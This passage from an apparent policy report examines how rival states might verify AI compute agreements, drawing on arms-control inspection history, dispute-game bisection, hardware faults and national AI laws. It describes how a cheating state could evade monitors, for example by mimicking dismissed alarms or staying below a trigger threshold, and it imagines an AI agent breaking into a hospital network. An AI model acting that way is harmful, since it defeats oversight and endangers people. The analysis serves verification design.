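Even small amounts of customer data are sensitive, and the customers never agreed to let a rival state's computer read their conversations. A verdict can harm them without quoting those conversations. If the environment reports the hash of a suspicious answer, and A's public manifest shows when the answer was sent, B may be able to work out who asked for it. Some of those reports will be false alarms.

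AI inspectors can limit what people see. In *Agentic Witnessing*, a scheme that Cankaya cites, an AI auditor reads private files and can return only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore reveals at most 2 bits. The environment could also report only how many of 3,000 sampled answers looked suspicious, and identify individual records only if that count exceeded an agreed limit.

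## What does the record of challenge inspections in arms control show?

Since the Cold War, states have let their rivals' inspectors into missile bases, army depots and chemical plants under terms negotiated in great detail. A challenge inspection is the most confrontational kind of visit, because one treaty party suspects another of a violation and demands to see a particular site. Much as in a dispute game, one state makes a declaration, another doubts it and issues a challenge, and inspectors carry out a limited check.

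In a dispute game, the search leads the referee to the disputed step, whereas a state requesting a challenge inspection must say at the outset where inspectors should look. If it names the wrong building, they find nothing and the accused state looks innocent.

### How Article IX works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states declare their relevant sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. The OPCW had carried out 6,600 of these routine inspections by October 2017, or nearly one a day (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Challenge inspections are mainly for places that a state has not declared.

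Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the other state may not refuse. A member with a milder doubt can first ask for an explanation, which the other state must give within 10 days, and then ask the OPCW's Executive Council to press for a better one or bring in experts. The treaty encourages members to try these steps first but doesn't require them before a challenge. Cankaya's plan for data centres still lacks graduated steps of this kind.

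The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop a challenge that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. The council has 12 hours to act and needs 31 votes, three-quarters of all its members, so an abstention helps the accuser. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, an inspection would go ahead only if 30 of 51 council members voted for it. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose between these defaults, and the test-ban treaty's rule makes it much easier for a powerful state's allies to protect it.

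The detailed rules are in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspectors come from the OPCW's own staff, and none may be a citizen of either state in the dispute. The accuser may send an observer. If the accused state turns the observer away, the final report has to mention it. For a site that the accused state never declared, the clock runs as follows:

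| Hours after the inspectors land | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | It starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | It brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 | It lets them in |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |

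The 192-hour (eight-day) maximum comes from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), which is for American companies that might receive a challenge inspection. The accused state can have up to five days between learning which site will be inspected and giving inspectors access.

The inspected state can spend much of that time arguing about the boundary. Greengarden expects that Syria, if challenged, would have proposed a much narrower boundary. The annex doesn't allow this, because an alternative boundary has to contain the whole requested area. But a state can propose a larger one and negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. Meanwhile the inspectors may watch the exits and take air and soil samples from a strip 50 metres wide outside the boundary.

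### What the accused state may cover up

Once inside the site, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see, under the rules of managed access. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether listed substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

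Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, written shortly before the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2007, describes the OPCW's software for the yes-or-no option. A portable instrument measures the molecular fingerprint of a sample, and the program compares it with a database of about 2,000 listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The operator sees the matches but never the raw data. This protects a company's trade secrets, but it also hides any poison that isn't on the list, which gives a cheater a strong reason to develop a new one. If the challenge concerns a new poison, the inspectors can insist on seeing all the data, and they report a refusal to the Executive Council.

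An AI agreement that allowed only fixed yes-or-no questions would have the same blind spot. Managed access suits a chemical plant better than a data centre. Even with a plant's computers switched off, an inspector can learn a lot from the pipes, the ventilation and a soil sample. In a data centre, almost all the evidence is on the computers that the host is allowed to log off.

After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An abusive accuser may have to pay some of the costs. To decide whether there was abuse, the council has to judge the accuser's motives, which the referee in a dispute game never does.

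### Why nobody has used it

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Tucker points out that by 2007 the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting an inspection of any of them.

Tucker attributes the absence of challenges mostly to the risks for the accuser. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request. The inspectors may find no clear proof, especially if the accuser doesn't know the exact location. The accused state can retaliate by demanding to see a sensitive site in the accuser's country, and the Executive Council might block the request. Many governments would rather raise such matters privately. Tucker adds that every year without a challenge makes the first one a bigger political step.

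A more favourable explanation is that the right to challenge deters cheating, so nobody needs to use it, just as nobody needs to dispute an honest result in a dispute game. Syria, which joined in 2013, is strong evidence against this. It declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. A year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The new government now lets OPCW teams visit such places, but any member could have demanded to see them while Assad ruled.

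Greengarden examines the best opportunity any country had to request a challenge inspection. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. They knew exactly where the centre was, and the strike made their suspicion public. Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

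That weakens two of Tucker's explanations in this case, the unknown location and the wish to avoid confrontation. The Council's power to block an inspection also seems a poor explanation, since Syria's friends would have needed 31 votes. The fear that inspectors would find nothing fits better. The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice under a separate decision on Syria and reported no listed chemicals and no forbidden activity. But Syria had received notice of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it for security reasons, and let the inspectors in on 25 February, and they did not see every area. Chlorine also has many lawful uses, so inspectors who found cylinders would still have had to show what Syria intended to do with them.

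Governments that suspect a violation have also had procedures other than challenge inspections. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reported in 2025 that Ukraine had asked the OPCW's governing body to investigate Russian munitions used against its troops. Investigators of an attack can draw on victims and witnesses, so they depend less on what is still inside a building than challenge inspectors do.

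### Inspections by quota

Inspectors have visited sensitive sites far more often under treaties that gave each side a fixed number of visits and required no accusation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. The inspectors named the site only after landing, and the host had nine hours to get them there.

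The treaty also let each side continuously monitor one of the other's factories. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned missile (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors monitored what left the factory, not how it made missiles, and Cankaya's network taps follow a similar principle.

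Quota visits covered only sites on an agreed list. The United States had earlier proposed inspections at any site, but backed away in 1987 once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in secret US facilities. B may likewise not want a right to inspect any site if A would have it too.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under a cover that hid their design but let the inspectors count them. This is very close to sampling a committed record, because the hosts had to declare the number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. The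 inspectors learned only what they needed to check the declared number.

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors had found no major violation, but the inspections gave the United States no way to make Russia continue them.

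The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Once the reductions were complete, each country had to accept inspections every year equal in number to 15% of its declared units and depots. Other members could also request a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse. A host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited weapons. Russia stopped accepting inspections in December 2007 and left the treaty in 2023.

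### When North Korea refused

In the best-known refusal, North Korea turned down an inspection that no rival state had formally demanded. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in 1992 gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, reporting that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the declared waste.

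In February 1993, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold undeclared waste. American satellite pictures helped persuade the agency's board to support the request. North Korea called the sites military and refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

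North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A deal with the United States the following year froze its reactor but postponed the question of the two sites. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The inspectors succeeded at detection. They compared a declaration with physical evidence, found a contradiction and worked out where the missing evidence probably was. A dispute game would have ended there with a ruling. The IAEA could neither force its way in nor punish the refusal of access, though other governments learned a good deal from it.

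### Who inspects, and who raises the alarm

The most systematic comparison of such treaties with AI comes from a database at Uppsala University. After a research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. The team attributes this difference to the difficulty of coordinating mutual inspections among hundreds of states rather than two, and to the findings of a neutral body being harder to dismiss as political.

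The numbers only partly support this. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, and under the CFE Treaty some 30 states inspected each other. The mechanisms also aren't independent examples, because each treaty has three on average. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the precedent points towards each side using its own inspectors, as in Cankaya's plan.

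Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. Bilateral treaties relied more on each state's own satellites and other intelligence tools. The database's 10 clauses against interfering with these tools and 7 bans on hiding things from them are all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause in an AI agreement could forbid states from disguising data centres or their power supply.

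Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any data companies volunteer. Routine visits, requests from member states and anomalies in the data could all lead to an on-site inspection. An unusual pattern in computing would automatically start the challenge procedure, without any state having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this because states don't use formal challenges when the violator has a great power as its patron.

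This would solve the problem Tucker describes, since nobody would have to reveal intelligence or risk retaliation. The political argument would then be about the choice of trigger. If the trigger is too sensitive, lawful work will set it off constantly, and if it is too lax, A can learn the threshold and stay below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work. A trigger also doesn't guarantee access. In North Korea, the alarm came from laboratory results and an international official, but inspectors were still refused entry.

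### Where the comparison breaks down

Many of these difficulties don't arise when B challenges records whose hashes it already holds. B can do this every day without accusing anyone, because a computer picks the records at random, as the New START inspectors picked missiles. A can't use a five-day delay to clean up, because it can't change data it has committed to. The checks also take little computing time. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. One AI chip could re-run 3,000 short answers in less than half an hour, once both sides had agreed on a place to do it.

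At a hidden data centre, however, B must again demand entry to a building, with all the risks that have kept Article IX unused. Computation is also easier to hide than missiles, because a state can copy a model or send it over a cable. INF inspectors could be confident that a missile they saw destroyed was gone, but A can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

Physical evidence can also last for years. Greengarden mentions a Kurdish village in Iraq where a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas more than four years after the bombing. A wiped server is more like chlorine, which disperses quickly and leaves very little behind. The convention's rules let inspectors examine vehicles leaving a suspected site, but not the people leaving or their private cars. That makes sense for drums of chemicals, but a person could carry out a terabyte of model weights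 on a drive in their pocket.

The chips are bulkier, and A would struggle to remove 10,000 of them within five days while inspectors watched the exits. The inspectors would then find a large cluster but might not learn what it had computed. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors would also have to look for small clusters, which draw less power and take less time to clear out.

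Andersson Sundén and colleagues see lawful uses as a deeper difference. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and most of the chemical attacks in Syria used chlorine, which drug makers and many other industries need. But this is not encouraging for AI, since inspectors would have struggled to prove purpose at Barzah.

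The INF inspectors had an easier task because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, so the presence of one was a violation. An AI agreement could similarly require states to register every large cluster. B's inspectors would then only have to show that an unregistered cluster exists, regardless of its stated purpose, and they could do that without logging in to any computer.

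## Who would referee a dispute between rival states?

When A and B disagree about declared work, they can narrow the dispute to a calculation small enough for each to do itself. Suppose they dispute one number in the result of a matrix multiplication, and that number is the sum of 4,096 products. If their software adds the products in order from first to last, as RepOps does, they can compare running totals and halve the range 12 times until they reach the addition of a single product. Its three inputs are the running total that both accept, one weight, and the value that the weight multiplies, which together take up 12 bytes at 32 bits each. A's engineers could read the numbers out across a table, and each delegation could work out the answer on its own computer. The rounding rules are public, so neither side needs a neutral judge to do the sum.

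A would reveal one weight per dispute. It would also have to hash its matrices in small pieces beforehand, because checking one number against the hash of a whole matrix requires the whole matrix. Each piece would be hashed with a secret random number so that no one could guess its contents from the hash.

That leaves four questions that arithmetic can't answer:

- Which program did A declare?
- Did A withhold data or miss a deadline?
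- Was the mismatch a fault or a fraud?
- What should happen to A if it cheated?

Hashes settle most arguments about the declared program, provided A handed them over in advance. But people still have to interpret the agreement. If it caps training FLOPs without specifying whether to count operations that chips repeat to save memory, the hashes can't settle what the negotiators meant.

Disputes over missing data are hard to referee. If B complains that A never supplied the data behind a challenged hash, and A hands it over an hour later, an outsider can't tell whether A was late or B's complaint was false. Blockchains avoid this problem by making everyone publish their data, but A can't publish its data. In Cankaya's evaluation environment, optical splitters send the same input to the clusters of A, B and a third party, so each has its own record of what arrived and when.

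### Fault or fraud?

Cankaya calls the third question the attribution problem. A failed check doesn't show whether A cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case.

Mistakes in A's records are the easiest to clear up. If an engineer forgot to log a software update, A can name the right version, and an exact replay should then match every bit. A would struggle to find a false explanation that also produced an exact match. But a correction can also confirm a violation. If an answer reproduces only with an unapproved model, everyone knows what ran, but A may still claim that somebody loaded the wrong file by mistake.

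Chip faults are harder to confirm. At the error rates quoted earlier, the three-month example run would contain 200 to 2,000 silent errors. Developers report far fewer. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and Google's Gemini team estimated that they could affect training every one or two weeks. Google's rate would give 6 to 13 in three months. The gap is probably partly because developers notice only the errors that disturb training, whereas an exact replay would expose nearly every changed bit.

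Some harmful errors are also hard to notice. Xia and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training two small models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. Errors in most parts of the forward pass made the model's performance dip sharply and then recover. Errors in the attention calculation, which determines how much the model draws on each word, caused only a small dip at first but did the most lasting damage. An honest A could therefore train a corrupted model for weeks without knowing it.

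The team's remedy is to do that calculation twice and compare the results, while monitoring the rest of the model for sudden changes. This slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. The remedy could also help with attribution, because A could log each fault when it happened. A fault that A reported before B chose which step to check is more believable than one A mentions only after failing the check.

Repeating a calculation exposes a passing fault, but a permanently damaged chip may give the same wrong answer twice. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent and recurring faults, found that training can look normal even while such a fault is corrupting it. Inspectors could rerun the disputed operation on the damaged chip to see whether the error returns. But *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that some faults recur only under certain temperatures,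 workloads or power fluctuations, so a faulty chip could pass the inspectors' test even though A had told the truth.

Investigators might also recognise a fault by the pattern of wrong numbers it leaves. Researchers still know little about these patterns in data centre chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes three million hours of simulation to study them, in which the team introduced faults into individual logic gates. The work is meant to make chips more reliable. If investigators used a catalogue of such patterns, a forger could study it too.

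### Cheating that looks like noise

A dispute game helps investigators tell a hardware fault from a swapped model because it finds the first operation where two runs differ, before the error spreads. A flipped bit usually changes only a few numbers there, while a different model changes nearly all of them. An allowance for faults should therefore limit both the size and the number of differences A may have. Otherwise A could replace all its weights in one step and claim it was a fault.

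Small, deliberate differences are harder to distinguish from faults. Suppose honest data centres fail one check in 1,000 for innocent reasons. In a month with 3,000 checks, B expects three failures. If A also falsifies 0.1% of its records, B will find about six. Honest data centres would have six or more failures in about one month in twelve, so B has no fair basis for an accusation. After a year, B would have found about 72 failures where it expected 36. The probability of finding that many by chance is less than one in a million.

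B can make this calculation only if it knows how often honest systems fail. A would have a reason to make its systems look unreliable during the advance tests that Cankaya proposes, because a high normal failure rate would give it more room to cheat later. B could run the same tests on its own data centres for comparison.

The number of alarms matters as much as their accuracy. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, every million checks would produce 10,000 alarms, far more than people could investigate. B's staff would start dismissing the common kinds automatically. A also sees the verdicts, so it could work out which kinds B no longer examines and disguise violations to look like them. B could counter this by fully investigating a random sample of the dismissed alarms, so that imitating any kind would carry a risk of being caught.

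### From a failed check to a finding

Nobody has yet designed the stages of growing disclosure that, in Cankaya's plan, would lead to a finding of error or malice. The working paper asks specialists what weapons inspections could teach. A procedure built from measures that researchers have already proposed might run as follows:

1. All three clusters repeat the check, in case one of them made the error. B learns nothing new.
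2. A has a few days to correct its record, and the clusters repeat the work with the correction.
3. A identifies the chip that did the work, and inspectors re-run the disputed operation on it.
4. B draws a larger sample from the same chips, dates and software version.
5. Inspectors interview A's engineers and read the maintenance logs.

An honest A would usually want to stop at the second stage, because the later stages reveal how it runs its data centre. A might also want to stop there if it were cheating, so the agreement would have to give B, or somebody else, the right to continue.

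Even the last stage might not produce an answer, since a fault that never recurs leaves nothing to find. Cankaya's requirement that every investigation end in a finding of error or malice is therefore probably too strict. The parties could instead count the unexplained cases and attach consequences to the total, much as a driver loses a licence after too many minor offences. A could then avoid blame for one unexplained fault but not for an unlimited number.

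### Machines that must agree

In Cankaya's plan, the evaluation environment releases a verdict only if the clusters of all three parties agree. Engineers have long used a similar method in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, mostly to guard against breakdowns rather than sabotage. Several computers do the same calculation and compare results before acting.

Requiring unanimity protects A's secrets but gives every party a veto. If A has cheated, its cluster can block the verdict by reporting that everything matched. B then learns only that the clusters disagreed.

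With a majority rule, two clusters could overrule the third. But the third party would then decide every case in which A and B disagree, effectively making it the referee. States that can't agree on a judge may find it just as hard to agree on whose computer gets the deciding vote. Bisection could settle disagreements about arithmetic without a deciding vote, but it couldn't settle a disagreement between AI inspectors about whether a customer used a model for a forbidden purpose.

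### A commission of the two sides

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, relied on commissions in which the two sides had equal standing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 created the Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. None had a neutral chair or a way for one side to outvote the other. The Standing Consultative Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

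Privacy made it easier to settle complaints that had innocent explanations. In 1973, the Soviet Union complained that American crews had put shelters over missile silos, which could have hidden work on the missiles from satellites. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather, and a few years later it cut their size by about half. A clerical error in an AI record could be handled in a similar way, with one side explaining and correcting it without a public accusation.

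The commissions achieved much less when one side kept denying a violation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet Union insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia avoided discussion under New START by postponing a session of the commission due to open in Cairo in November 2022.

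None of the treaties provided for a higher judge. Each let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and New START required three. Those periods may be too long for an AI agreement, because A could complete the example training run before they ended.

### A secretariat and a council

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the agency's 35-member board may report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state diverted nuclear material. The board only has to find that the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion.

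The agreement also makes stalling difficult. Either side can take most disputes to three arbitrators. If the other side doesn't name its arbitrator within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. But a state can't take the board's finding on diversion to arbitration, and the board can demand urgent action while arbitration over other matters continues.

A similar rule for AI would let a council rule against A once too many of its records had gone unexplained, whatever the cause. The council wouldn't need to prove intent, but it could end up punishing an honest country for bad chips or careless engineers. The parties would have to set the limit on unexplained records high enough to allow for ordinary faults but low enough that a cheater could gain nothing useful while staying under it.

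Councils also vote politically. The IAEA board's 2005 finding that Iran had not complied with its obligations passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Governments fought over whether inspectors should attribute attacks in Syria at all. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but had no authority to name the culprit. A joint OPCW-UN body had that authority until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the power to their own secretariat. An AI agreement would avoid such a fight mid-crisis if it settled beforehand who may declare a mismatch deliberate.

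Enforcement is a weaker point. A council could refer a serious case to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. A ruling against either of them would mostly inform other governments, which could then impose their own penalties.

### Third states and automatic ledgers

Third states could break a tie, provided neither rival controls their votes. The 1953 Korean armistice created a commission to inspect military reinforcements but gave it no tie-breaking member. The UN side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, the North Korean and Chinese side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the two pairs often disagreed. The American-led UN Command ended the inspections in the South in 1956, complaining of obstruction in the North. In arbitration, the two arbitrators chosen by the parties elect a third, which prevents an even split.

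A public ledger could automate part of the referee's work. On the blockchain system Optimism, a program runs the last disputed instruction itself and gives each side three and a half days on a chess-style clock. A side that runs out of time loses. A and B could record their hashes and deadlines on a ledger that several countries run together, so that neither could backdate a declaration.

But the program can judge only what the parties publish, and A's data has to stay secret. It would also treat a missed deadline the same way whether A was stalling or had a power outage. Even on blockchains, people keep some control. In August 2024, after auditors found flaws in Optimism's dispute system, its managers temporarily restricted it to approved participants. Rival states would have to agree on who could impose such restrictions.

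| Candidate referee | What it could decide | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that must agree | Whether a sampled record reproduces and meets fixed rules | No verdict leaves the room |
| Bilateral commission | Ambiguous declarations and innocent explanations | Talks continue until one side gives in or leaves |
| Secretariat and council | Whether a state has shown that it complied, and some penalties | The council votes, but a great power can block UN enforcement |
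| Third states | Which of two conflicting results to accept | An even number of judges can split |
| Public ledger | Who committed to what, and who missed a deadline | The side that runs out of time loses |

An agreement could combine several of these. A shared ledger might track deadlines while the machines check samples, and a commission could handle any mismatches the checks leave unexplained. Between the United States and China, the commission seems the most likely starting point, because neither would have to accept an outside judge. It is also the option most likely to leave a serious accusation unresolved.

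### Proposals for an international body

Besides Andersson Sundén and colleagues, several others have proposed a permanent organisation for AI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or compute. Also in 2023, Robert Trager (later a co-author of Harack's) and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and members would not trade certain AI-related goods with countries that failed certification.

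Under MIRI's more restrictive draft treaty, published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how states use them.

Cankaya's list of example rules gives an outside body a much smaller role. Developers would send at least one independent organisation hashes of all their checkpoints and of the training data used between them. The organisation would not see the contents or have to judge anybody, but it could settle an argument about which records A had declared and when. Rivals would find it easier to accept this body than one that inspects or punishes them, although somebody else would still have to decide whether a mismatch was fraud.

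### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, have announced no checks of this kind, but they have resumed talking. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) says would end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. At their September summit in Washington, they also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

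*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the accounts each side published of their talks. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange by November. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange in November. The difference is harmless in a press release, but a referee would need one text that both sides accept.

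The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, cited Reuters reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed the channel in September, and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems,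 according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A dispute game could not solve either problem. Re-running a targeting program gives the same output whether or not an officer reviewed that output, and a log showing that someone pressed "approve" doesn't show whether they had time to think. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, well below their rating for rules on data centres.

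The latest report, Free Press Journal's December article *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, draws on the South China Morning Post and describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an international council with power over American companies unlikely for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

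Setting up the incident channel would still require some of the groundwork that a referee would need. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the two governments to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. Paul Triolo, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. He said an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger for use of the channel.

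Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network, the US government would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and most of the evidence would be on computers in China.

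## Would it help auditors and regulators check AI companies?

If the AI agent that broke into the American hospital's network came from an American laboratory, a court could order the laboratory to hand over its logs and punish anyone who falsified them. The US government wouldn't have to negotiate for the evidence. Rival states have no such court above them. The law can also protect the secrets that a company hands over.

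An auditor with legal access has much less need for a dispute game, because they can read the company's logs, pick a few jobs and repeat them, much as financial auditors recalculate a sample of a company's figures. Similarly, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, mostly recommends transparency for American companies, such as legal duties to report incidents, but recommends verification technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties".

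### What companies already have to declare

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule that a referee could check. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. PPC Land reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

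The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. A developer may use either of two formulas:

C = N × L × H × U

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the hardware formula, N is the number of chips, L the time they ran, H their rated speed and U their utilization. In the formula for large language models, P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The hardware formula depends on utilization, so it has the weakness already described for compute accounting. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples.

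The European Commission also settles several questions that a referee would otherwise have to decide. Developers must include fine-tuning and the training of any existing weights they start from, so splitting one large run into several small ones doesn't lower the total. They must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including samples they throw away. They can leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and operations that chips repeat to save memory. Every operation counts equally, whatever number format the chip uses.

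Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From 2028, developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read the material on site without taking notes.

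Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act doesn't require the auditor to check the developer's compute figure, even though that figure determines whether the developer needs an auditor. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest model therefore doesn't have to hire an auditor, the person most likely to question that number.

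California has passed a law regulating AI auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must join a public register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and their reports must list any important gaps in the evidence they received. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill along with SB 813, which CIO Dive says sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

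In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their safety controls are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

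| Rule | Compute figure | What outsiders have to check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated by the developer | Nothing automatically, but the Commission can ask for information and evaluate the model |
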